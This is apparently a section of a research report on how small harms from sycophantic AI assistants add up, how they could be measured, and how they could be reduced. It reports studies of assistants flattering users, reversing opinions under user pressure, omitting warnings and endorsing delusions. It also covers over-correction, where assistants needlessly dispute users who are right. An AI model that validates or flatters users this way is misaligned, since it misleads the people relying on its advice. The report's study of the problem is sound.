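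Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* They point to research on implicit bias, the unconscious associations that a computer test is supposed to measure. In their view, researchers who claimed that its small effects accumulate could neither show this nor say how it would happen. Primbs and colleagues also warn that in large psychological datasets almost everything is slightly correlated with everything else, in some fields perhaps by as much as 0.10. A correlation of 0.05 between AI use and bad decisions would therefore prove very little without random assignment.

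They also discuss bulletproof vests, which have a tiny average effect on survival across a population, because few people get shot, but a large effect for those who do. They argue that most psychological effects aren't like this, since studies usually involve people whom the researchers expect to be affected. But a missing warning is like a missing vest. In the worked example, agreeableness spoils only one decision in 500 overall, but one in ten of those where the assistant left out a warning.

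The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Abelson, and Funder and Ozer, also require a reliable effect and some reason to expect it to accumulate. For agreeable assistants, experiments partly meet the first requirement by showing that making an assistant more agreeable changes people's choices. There is much less evidence that the effect accumulates, because no study has followed the quality of people's decisions over months or years of use.

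### What could stop the harm from adding up?

People may get used to agreement and stop reacting to it, which psychologists call habituation. This could gradually reduce the extra confidence they gain when an assistant agrees with them. But someone who has learned to ignore praise may still overlook a problem that the assistant didn't mention. The evidence that people become indifferent is also weak. Cheng and colleagues expect the opposite, because agreement increased people's trust in the assistant and could lead them to use it more, though their experiments were too short to test this.

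Harm can accumulate even if it doesn't grow with each conversation. Funder and Ozer describe a woman whose job makes her slightly more irritable with her husband in the evenings. She recovers overnight, so the effect never gets stronger, but after two years of slightly more frequent arguments the marriage may have suffered. An assistant that nudges a user by the same small amount every time could do similar damage to a friendship or the user's savings.

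Other people catch many mistakes before they do any damage. If they catch 80% of the 200,000 bad decisions in the worked example, 40,000 remain. But people who had talked to a sycophantic assistant were more likely to feel that they had discussed their situation enough, so they may consult others less. Suppose friends and colleagues normally stop half of the 20 million unsound plans. If users consulted them slightly less, so that they stopped only 49%, another 200,000 bad plans would go ahead, doing as much damage as all the missing warnings.

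Some choices are easy to reverse. A person who takes up an unsuitable hobby on an assistant's advice can quit, and loses only the price of the equipment. She may also learn from the mistake and make others like it less often. Unnecessary surgery can't be undone, and few people buy enough houses to learn from a bad purchase. An estimate that gives every decision equal weight will therefore exaggerate the harm from everyday choices and understate the harm from rare, permanent ones.

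Anvari and colleagues mention research on hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's happiness to return to its usual level after a change in their lives. A study that measured happiness a year after a bad decision might therefore find no effect, even if the person was still poorer or had lost a friend. Whether the harm has gone depends on whether one counts only lost happiness as harm.

A loss to the user may also be a gain to someone else. If an assistant's encouragement leads the nurse to pay £500 too much for the car, her colleague is £500 better off. The transfer may be unfair, but counting her loss without subtracting his gain would overstate the total loss to the population. Delayed treatment and needless lawsuits are different because the health, time or money lost doesn't go to anyone else.

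### When everyone asks the same few models

Random errors cancel only if they are fairly independent, and a handful of models advise most users. If one model is wrong about consumer law, everyone who asks it that question may hear the same mistake. When the results of any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, the random variation in the total becomes:

s × √(N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ])

Even a tiny correlation between errors has a large effect. With 100 million decisions, s = 1 and ρ = 0.0001, the random variation rises from 10,000 to about 1 million, ten times the harm from the bias in the first table. These shared errors could be helpful or harmful, but they wouldn't average out. More users doesn't help much, because they all rely on the same few models and so share the same errors.

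Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that relying on the same algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or one from a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

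If both firms use the algorithm, the second has to take the next name on the same list, but if both use recruiters, it gets a fresh opinion that may correct a mistake in the first ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. After filling the first, the committee can take the runner-up or meet again the next day to rank the remaining candidates afresh. In many cases, meeting again gives a better result on average.

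The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since a weaker rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that would leave both firms with worse hires on average than if neither used it. Each firm would still do better to use it, whatever the other does. This isn't true of every more accurate algorithm, because a nearly perfect one would improve hiring even if both firms used it.

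A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

These results matter most where users compete for the same thing, such as a job, a flat or shares. They matter little for whether the nurse should apologise to her colleague. Agreement may reduce this problem. If each firm used an assistant that endorsed its recruiter's ranking, the two rankings would stay independent, but they would also keep all the recruiters' mistakes. An assistant that agreed less might improve each firm's ranking but make the two more alike.

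People are also less likely to catch each other's mistakes when they rely on the same model. Suppose the nurse and her husband each overlook one problem in five. If they judge a plan independently, only 4% of the problems will get past both of them, but as many as 20% could if they both rely on the same assistant's answer.

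## How could the total be measured?

Every input in the worked example of 200,000 bad decisions was invented. To replace them with measurements, researchers would have to find out how often people ask an assistant about real decisions, how often it leaves out a warning, and what happens afterwards. No single data source covers all of this. AI companies hold the conversations, courts and hospitals record some of the results, and often only the users know which way they were leaning before they asked.

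| Method | Data needed | Who holds the data | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Transcripts of real use | AI companies | How often assistants over-agree, and on which subjects |
| Randomised trial | Two versions of an assistant, and users' later outcomes | AI companies and users | Whether a franker assistant leads to better decisions |
| Natural experiment | Date of a sudden change, and outcomes before and after | AI companies and whoever records the outcomes | The same, if nothing else changed at that time |
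| Outcome records | Court cases, diagnoses, insolvencies, complaints | Courts, hospitals, regulators | Whether bad outcomes are becoming more common |
| Panels and diaries | Leaning, advice, choice and later regret | Users | How advice turns into a decision |

### Conversation logs

A company can count over-agreement in real conversations without its staff reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool Anthropic uses. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what kind of advice the user wants, and software sorts the answers into groups. Researchers see only the groups and their sizes.

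Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Counting each user once left about 639,000, and in 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded these conversations on whether Claude challenged the user, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and was frank.

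The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of the requests for guidance but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Sycophancy was also about twice as common when users pushed back against Claude.

The 9% figure seems low beside the experiment in which a chatbot's arguments mostly favoured the user's leaning because the grader checked for something more obvious. It would probably have caught an assistant that said it was a great idea to quit a job without a plan, but missed the problem with the reply the nurse got about the car. Detecting a missing objection requires knowing what a good adviser would have raised. A company could come closer to detecting these omissions by taking a sample of real requests, reversing the user's leaning in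 each, and comparing the two replies.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They graded each conversation, from none to severe, on its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over the user's decisions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Among the moderate and severe cases of this kind, the most common cause was sycophantic validation.

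The mild cases are closer to the small harms considered here. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about one conversation in 60 showed mild potential to distort beliefs. This grade covers replies that are sycophantic or don't correct a minor error. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 1.7 million mild cases daily. But the grading is least certain at this end of the scale. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's grades fell within one step of a human's, and a conversation that the model graded as mild and the human graded as harmless would still count as agreement by that standard.

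Even a fairly good grader can distort a count. Suppose it catches 80% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true rate is 10%, it will flag 17% of replies. If the true rate falls by half, to 5%, it will still flag 13.5%. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

They can learn the error rates only by comparing the grader with people, and people often disagree about what counts as endorsement.

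Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because they count only harm that users revealed in the same conversation.

User ratings don't reliably measure these harms. People gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others, and those who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

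### Separating harmful agreement from harmless

Much agreement is harmless, so a useful count would have to exclude it. Jiang and colleagues tried to isolate one harmful kind, in which a model reverses its opinion to agree with the user. They had trained software to recognise these reversals. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, was good or bad. They asked each model every question 30 times and kept the topic if at least 80% of the answers matched. They then asked again in a new conversation, in which the user stated a preference for the other side but gave no argument for it.

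Gemini 3 Flash switched sides least often, in 5% of replies, and Mistral-7B, a small older model, switched most often, in 56%. More capable models generally switched less often. The average rate across models was 39% for education, 32% for relationships and 13% for health.

The replies are "harmful" only by definition, because nobody acted on them. Some of the switches may even have been reasonable, since a person's stated preference can help show whether a hobby or a job is a good choice for them. The definition also excludes most mild validation. If an assistant would have approved of the nurse's plan anyway and only drops an objection to please her, it has not reversed its opinion.

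Tests in which a user disputes the model's answer have a similar weakness. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a single rate of changed answers doesn't separate justified corrections from cases where the model just gives in. The effect of mild disagreement was also about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was unsure than on those where it was certain. Researchers can therefore get a high or a low rate from the same model by choosing different questions.

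Better classifiers would still measure only people's exposure to agreeable answers, because logs don't record what happens after a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In its study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned also seeking help elsewhere, but others may have done so without mentioning it.

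### Giving some users a franker assistant

The most convincing test would be for a company to give a random half of its users a franker assistant and compare how the two groups' decisions turn out. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including how difficult their decisions are. A difference larger than chance could explain would then be due to the assistant.

Such a trial would have to be very large. In the worked example, agreeableness spoiled one decision in 500. If 10.0% of decisions turned out badly with the franker assistant, 10.2% would do so with the agreeable one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

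n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ d² = 15.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 353,000

Here p is the rate of bad decisions and d is the difference in that rate between the groups. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of d, so detecting a difference of one percentage point would require only about 14,000 people per group.

This assumes that everyone in the trial asks the assistant about the decision. If only a tenth do, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.02 percentage points, and the trial needs a hundred times as many people, about 35 million per group. Two groups of that size would equal about 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

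The company could avoid most of this increase by comparing only the people who asked about the decision. It would still need about 3.5 million users per group to find 353,000 who had asked. The comparison would be fair only if the franker assistant didn't discourage people from asking, which is a real risk if they prefer being agreed with.

The largest companies could easily enroll that many users, but they would find it harder to learn what happened to them. A company can easily count clicks and ratings, but these mostly show whether people liked the advice. It could ask users months later how their decisions turned out, though many wouldn't reply. It could also study decisions that leave a trace, such as purchases that people return, but the mistakes found this way tend to be the smallest and the easiest to reverse.

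Consent is another difficulty. Companies often test a new version of an assistant on some of their users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A company has to decide how frank its assistant should be with everyone, so varying this slightly between users seems no worse than choosing without evidence. Following someone's divorce or illness for a year is much more intrusive and should require explicit permission. But people who know that a trial is about flattery will watch for it, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

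As a compromise, researchers could ask people for permission to vary the assistant's style and contact them later. They wouldn't tell participants which style they had, and would explain the purpose at the end. But nobody would have asked permission from third parties, such as the nurse's colleague.

Outside researchers can run smaller trials without a company's help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, while software blocked more than 30 of the most popular ones. Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others and met more people in person. In about 8% of their written answers, they described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

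Researchers could use Zhao and colleagues' design to measure decisions, which the original study didn't do. The design would help answer Anthropic's question about whom people would have asked instead. But it compares having an assistant with having none, so it couldn't isolate the effect of agreeableness.

### When a model changes overnight

When an event outside users' control changes which assistant they have, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied one such event. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores lower on coding tests. Hua compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

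A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Suppose the share of an assistant's users who regret a large purchase falls from 10% to 9% after an update, while the share among non-users falls from 10% to 9.7%. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.7 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update.

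Hua measured the share of programmers' proposed changes that became part of a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a 1.4-point decrease to a 4.3-point increase, so there was no clear effect. About 93% of the changes had succeeded before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. The measure was also a weak indicator of quality, because in a sample of about 2,000 changes, the programmers had approved 95% themselves. Asking people whether they are satisfied with a decision could fail in the same way, because they too would be judging their own work, and most might say yes whatever advice they had received.

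The study also benefited from labels that recorded which model had helped with each change, but no such labels exist for decisions like leaving a job.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it ChatGPT's default model in place of GPT-4o. This may be the best date for studying agreeableness, because many people's assistant became franker at the same time. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the tests reported in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined how mood and topics changed around that date in a Reddit community of people with AI partners, but it did not measure the quality of decisions.

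Any study of the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have to allow for differences other than frankness, including GPT-5's greater ability. Some users also refused to accept the change. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the backlash was severe enough for OpenAI to temporarily restore GPT-4o as the default for paying users. The users most attached to GPT-4o may therefore have used the franker model least.

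Some changes to models have no clear date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that the same models behaved very differently in early October 2025 than they had in mid-August, even through the same interface. A researcher who relied on official release dates would put some people in the wrong group.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer to measuring an effect on users' thinking. It used updates to OpenAI's GPT models to test whether newer versions narrowed the range of concepts in heavy users' conversations. The results of all six analyses pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Researchers don't yet seem to have used a sudden change in a model to study whether people made better or worse decisions.

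A staggered release would provide better evidence than a release everywhere on the same date. If a company gave a franker model to one country in March and to a similar country in June, outcomes in the second country until June would show roughly what would have happened in the first without the new model. The company would have to disclose who received which version and when.

### Court, clinic and insolvency records

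Courts, hospitals, insolvency services and complaints bodies record many decisions that turned out badly. Their records include people who would never join a study, and often go back to years before ChatGPT was released. But the records rarely show whether the person had consulted an AI, and almost never show what it told them.

In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of US cases brought by people without a lawyer did not jump significantly when ChatGPT came out, but rose by about 3 percentage points a year afterwards. The gradual spread of ChatGPT could explain this rise, but so could anything else that has grown since 2022.

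Signs of AI drafting in complaints also became more common as ChatGPT gained users, with a correlation of 0.94 across 11 quarters. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that rise steadily over three years will be strongly correlated. It is some evidence that the method detects AI writing, but not that AI caused the extra lawsuits.

These records are far from measuring validation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI had visibly drafted 13.9% of all self-represented plaintiffs' complaints, the share Cohen-Sasson estimated for freely written complaints in two categories of case. That would be about 890 cases a quarter, while the number of self-represented cases rose by about 2,270. Either the method misses most AI use, which is quite possible because it can't detect someone who only asked for advice, or much of the increase has other causes.

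Even 890 would far overstate the number of people an assistant had talked into a weak claim, because it would include everyone who only wanted help with the writing.

Cohen-Sasson suggests surveying litigants and assessing the legal merit of a sample of complaints. Asking plaintiffs for their conversations with AI assistants before filing would be even more informative, though few might agree to share them.

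Serious outcomes are also rare, which makes small effects harder to detect. Suppose 3 people in 1,000 become insolvent in a year, and agreeable advice raises that rate by 2%, to 3.06 in 1,000. This is the same relative increase as from 10.0% to 10.2%, but by the earlier formula, a trial would need about 13 million people per group to detect it.

### Following people through a decision

A panel study could record what logs and public records leave out. Participants would note a decision they were facing, which way they were leaning and how sure they were. They would then consult anyone they liked, save any AI conversation, report what they chose, and say months later whether they regretted it. An expert who didn't know the outcome could judge whether the original plan was sound and whether the assistant had missed an important objection.

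A panel of ordinary size could estimate the inputs to the burden formula, although it would be too small to detect one extra bad decision in 500. For example, if assistants left out a needed warning in 10% of unsound plans, a random sample of about 860 unsound plans would be enough to estimate that share to within 2 percentage points.

A panel could also measure how many people would have heeded a warning that the assistant left out. After participants had talked to the assistant, researchers could randomly pick half of those who hadn't received the warning and show it to them. If 15% of that half changed their minds, compared with 5% of the others, about 140 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would then estimate the total by multiplying several separately measured quantities, so an error in any of them would carry through to the result.

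Panel results can be misleading. Writing down a leaning may make people think harder about it or feel committed to it. People who consult an assistant may also face harder decisions, or have fewer friends to ask, than those who don't. Regret is an imperfect guide because people often justify their past choices, and someone who never heard the objection to a choice may not know they have reason to regret it.

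Self-reports of AI use can be unreliable too. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had gone without AI for longer reported using it much less than other participants. Among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded use was small and not statistically significant.

Participants also drop out or change their habits. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 108 of the 439 people who completed the second survey had stopped using chatbots. Leaving them out made little difference to the study's conclusions. But in a study of advice, people might stop using an assistant because it misled them, and excluding them would hide some of the harm.

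### What share of bad decisions would disappear?

Epidemiologists often express the burden of a harmful exposure as a population attributable fraction. This is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]

In this formula, p is the share of the population exposed, and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. Suppose people take a quarter of their important decisions to an agreeable assistant, and the assistant's agreeableness raises the risk of a bad decision from 10.0% to 10.2%. Then p is 0.25, RR is 1.02, and the fraction is 0.005 ÷ 1.005, or about 0.5%. Out of a million bad decisions, roughly 5,000 would be due to agreeableness.

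The formula gives that answer only if the exposure caused the whole difference in risk. If people tend to take their hardest decisions to an assistant, those decisions will turn out worse even when the advice is excellent. The calculation would then count the effect of difficulty as harm from the assistant. The relative risk should therefore come from a randomised trial or a convincing natural experiment, but p can be estimated from logs and surveys.

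The result also depends on what the assistant is compared with. The same assistant could add harm compared with a franker assistant and prevent harm compared with having no adviser.

### What outside researchers can obtain

Some AI companies now publish a fair amount about how people use their products. OpenAI has released figures on what people ask ChatGPT about, and Anthropic has published its studies of guidance and disempowerment. Anthropic also plans to release more detailed usage figures more often through its Economic Index. The companies choose the questions and definitions used in these publications.

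Outsiders can test the models, but they may not be testing what the public uses. Researchers usually send questions through an API, a connection meant for software developers, while most people use an app or website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on APIs. They then gave four assistants the same quarrels from Reddit, both through an API and through the public app or website.

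The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic than the API versions, so the usual API tests may understate what people encounter. But DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, siding with both parties to the same quarrel in 82% of cases through its API and 43% through its website, so no single correction would work for every company. Klem and Peters have released software that automates testing through the websites, which should make this problem easier to avoid.

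In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data, which it believes no AI company had done publicly before. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations to answer its own questions. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say over the findings.

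The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This helps estimate how many decisions could be affected, although a consequential task, such as drafting a contract, is not always a decision.

The outside groups couldn't read the conversations either, so a badly worded question could put some in the wrong category without anyone noticing. The groups had practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and hasn't yet decided whether it can expand it.

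This kind of access would let outsiders check how often an assistant over-agrees, but it wouldn't let them follow one person from a conversation to its consequences. For that, they have to recruit participants and ask for their data, as Zhao and colleagues did. Of their 625 participants, 326 shared their ChatGPT usage records at the final follow-up.

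## What reduces the harm, and what does each remedy cost?

The simplest way to avoid an agreeable assistant's influence is to stop asking it for advice, but people who do so also lose useful information. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who talked to an ordinary chatbot made smaller errors than people who had no chat. Most remedies therefore try to keep the information and remove some of the unwarranted agreement. Developers can change the model, users can change how they ask and decide, and companies and governments can change the incentives.

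### Changing the training

Anthropic first studied how users push back when Claude gives relationship advice, for example by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then created artificial conversations with the same patterns, had Claude write two replies to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade the replies against the company's written principles. To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation.

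Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved on other subjects. But much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new data contributed. Its post also doesn't include a figure for how often the new model objected to people who were right.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that training on artificial examples made models less sycophantic. The method worked best when the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't classify as true or false on its own. This limits the method's use for personal advice, where the model often can't identify the right answer either.

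Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was in place before preference training, so correcting only that stage may leave much of it untouched. They recommend selecting data with sycophancy in mind from pre-training onwards, which would presumably cost more than a correction at the end.

Developers can also change what they reward the model for. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) wrote two opposing sets of evidence for each question and recorded the model's answer to each set with no pressure from a user. Then they added a user who claimed authority and insisted on one view, and rewarded the model for staying close to its unpressured answer. Because that answer depended on the evidence, the model couldn't earn the reward by giving the same answer whatever the evidence.

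The training reduced one form of sycophancy, adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests, by up to 17 percentage points on a separate test with kinds of pressure that the training had not included. Without safeguards, though, the model drifted towards short, noncommittal replies. One part of the reward also penalised agreement with the user's view even when the evidence supported that view, so giving that part too much weight could teach a model to object needlessly.

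### Changing a model's activity as it writes

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its replies in steps, from strongly rejecting the user to strongly flattering them. They looked for internal features that became steadily more active as the flattery increased, then switched those features off.

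Averaged across three signs of social sycophancy, the steered replies scored 33%. Replies produced with the best written instruction scored the same, and steering added about 10% to the cost of running the model. The test covered 50 scenarios and one fairly small model, and scores varied widely between scenarios.

In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) steered two small models away from features linked to recognising that they were addressing someone. In replies to people whom Reddit users had blamed for a quarrel, emotional validation fell by 9 to 25 percentage points. The models gave up correct answers under pressure only 1 to 5 points less often, so a method that reduces flattery may do little to stop models giving way. The researchers found no meaningful loss of conversational quality, but they had capped the strength of the steering to protect the models' accuracy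 on general knowledge. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so users of commercial assistants can't apply it themselves.

### When the assistant objects too much

An assistant can also dispute users who are right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are right and 200 are wrong, and a company trains its assistant to agree less.

| | Assistant agrees (before → after) | Assistant disagrees (before → after) |
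|---|---|---|
| User is right | 760 → 640 | 40 → 160 |
| User is wrong | 120 → 60 | 80 → 140 |

Total errors rose from 160 to 220, because the assistant now falsely reassures 60 fewer people but wrongly disputes 120 more. A test that included only users who were wrong would miss this increase and show that sycophancy had halved. The change is an improvement only if false reassurance does more than twice as much harm as a mistaken objection. That may be true when someone asks about chest pain, but it probably isn't when they are choosing a hobby.

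In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small models gave up correct answers when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, and whether they corrected wrong answers when shown good evidence. Training one model to hold its ground on fact-checking questions made it 33 points less likely to give way without reason, but also about 50 points less likely to correct its own mistakes.

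Training models to resist pressure and accept good evidence at the same time helped, but a trade-off remained in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why suppressing one tends to damage the other. Joint training can still improve both. On questions about obscure facts, it made the same model 47 points less likely to give way and 14 to 20 points more likely to accept good evidence.

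An evaluation therefore has to score the two errors separately. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval, the earlier benchmark, for including every switch between a right and a wrong answer in its overall sycophancy rate, even when the user had corrected the model. SycEval also passes replies that give the right answer but add undeserved praise. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tests whether instructions against sycophancy make a model's answers worse when the user is right. Decisions like the nurse's have no answer key, so experts would first have to judge which plans deserve an objection.

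### Asking in a different way

Users can reduce agreement by giving the assistant fewer claims to agree with. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They reworded each question as statements of varying certainty and sent all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded all the replies, including their own, for sycophancy.

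Replies to questions showed almost none. Replies to statements showed much more, especially when the user wrote "I believe" or "I am convinced". The researchers then tried three remedies on the statements:

| Remedy | Fall in the odds of a more sycophantic reply |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Have the model turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Have a separate model do the rewriting first | 81% |

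These percentages are derived from the researchers' statistical estimates. The experiment used single messages written by a model, and most replies already scored low for sycophancy, so the benefit in long conversations may differ. Dubois and colleagues also warn that automatic rewriting could change what someone meant or remove comfort they needed.

The nurse phrased her request as a question, but that wasn't enough because she also told the assistant what she wanted to do and why. A more neutral version would be "What should I compare when choosing between a private seller and a dealer?" *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) similarly suggests that dementia care staff ask about the ethical considerations of a measure instead of saying that they plan to introduce it. The drawback is that a neutral question can leave out useful context. If the nurse doesn't mention that the seller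 is a colleague, the assistant can't warn her about a possible dispute at work, so she should include the facts and leave out her preference.

Another option is to tell the assistant to challenge the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested an instruction to treat users' claims as "hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) gave nine models the same situations in eight wordings. Asking for an independent judgement tended to reduce sycophancy, while seeking reassurance or expressing distress often increased it. But *SWAY* (2026) found that plain instructions against sycophancy sometimes backfire, and that having the model consider the opposite assumption works better.

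The largest reported effect comes from a Georgia Tech simulation in which one instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%, according to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on agreeable chatbots (Lee, 2026). Delusions are easier to recognise than a slightly weak plan, so the same instruction may help less with ordinary decisions.

Lee also describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its ordinary settings. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful messages. But those who talked to the validating one enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. The ordinary model's effects were close to those of the validating one.

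A user can also ask for the missing objection directly, with a question like "What is the strongest reason not to do this?" When Okumura asked models to reconsider their business advice from a causal perspective, they usually supplied the warnings they had left out. But an assistant can produce an objection to any plan, so getting one is weak evidence against the plan. The nurse would need to ask how likely the gearbox is to fail and what a repair would cost.

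Jiang and colleagues suggest software that would warn users about sycophantic replies. Given one sycophantic reply and one that wasn't, their best detectors for GPT and Gemini models would pick out the sycophantic one only about 65% of the time, and the detectors were less accurate on models they had not been trained on. People would probably learn to ignore a warning that was wrong so often.

### Changing how the decision is made

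Before asking for advice, a person can write down what she thinks and how sure she is, without showing it to the assistant. If she later feels surer, she can check whether she has learned anything new or only heard her own view repeated. But people may feel committed to what they have written. In the calorie experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, people used advice better when they had not made their own estimate first.

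People can also apply "consider the opposite" to their own thinking. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave studies for and against the death penalty to people with strong views on it. Participants still favoured the evidence for their own side when told to be fair and unbiased, but not when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. The nurse could ask herself what she would think of the same car if a stranger were selling it.

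Software can make people stop and think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this "cognitive forcing" in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by making people wait for the suggestion or make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Like most of the medical experiments, this one didn't test an assistant that endorses the user's own mistake. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who committed to a diagnosis first still improved after reading the AI's opinion.

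For costly or irreversible choices, a competent human can provide a check that doesn't depend on the assistant. Suppose a mechanic charges £150 to inspect the nurse's car and would reliably find a fault that costs £1,500 to repair. The inspection is worth paying for if the chance of such a fault is above 10%. The same reasoning would rule out paying an expert to review a £40 purchase. The people who most need this remedy are the least able to get it. Some tell Claude they are asking an AI because they can't find or afford a professional.

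### Changing what companies measure

Companies could judge advice by how people feel about it later, for example by asking a sample of users after three months whether they would make the same decision again. Anthropic has suggested following up with people who received guidance from Claude. Answers given months later would be imperfect, but harder to inflate with flattery than instant ratings.

Published sycophancy scores would let customers compare products, but companies would train their models to do well on whatever the scores measured. If a score counted only how often an assistant agreed with users who were wrong, the assistant could improve its score by disagreeing with everyone. Tests should also use the public app, since Klem and Peters found that consumer versions often behaved differently from the versions researchers usually test.

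Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement that sycophancy brings, while users bear most of the risk. Developers may therefore avoid voluntary measures that would lose them customers.

### Regulation and liability

In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to large AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", asking for independent audits and procedures for reporting incidents. They were mainly concerned about severe harm, especially to children and vulnerable people. Audits could also detect mild validation if auditors compared replies to users with opposite leanings, but incident reports would miss it.

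The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. One is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. An assistant's mild agreement with everyone is not strategic, so it fits this description poorly.

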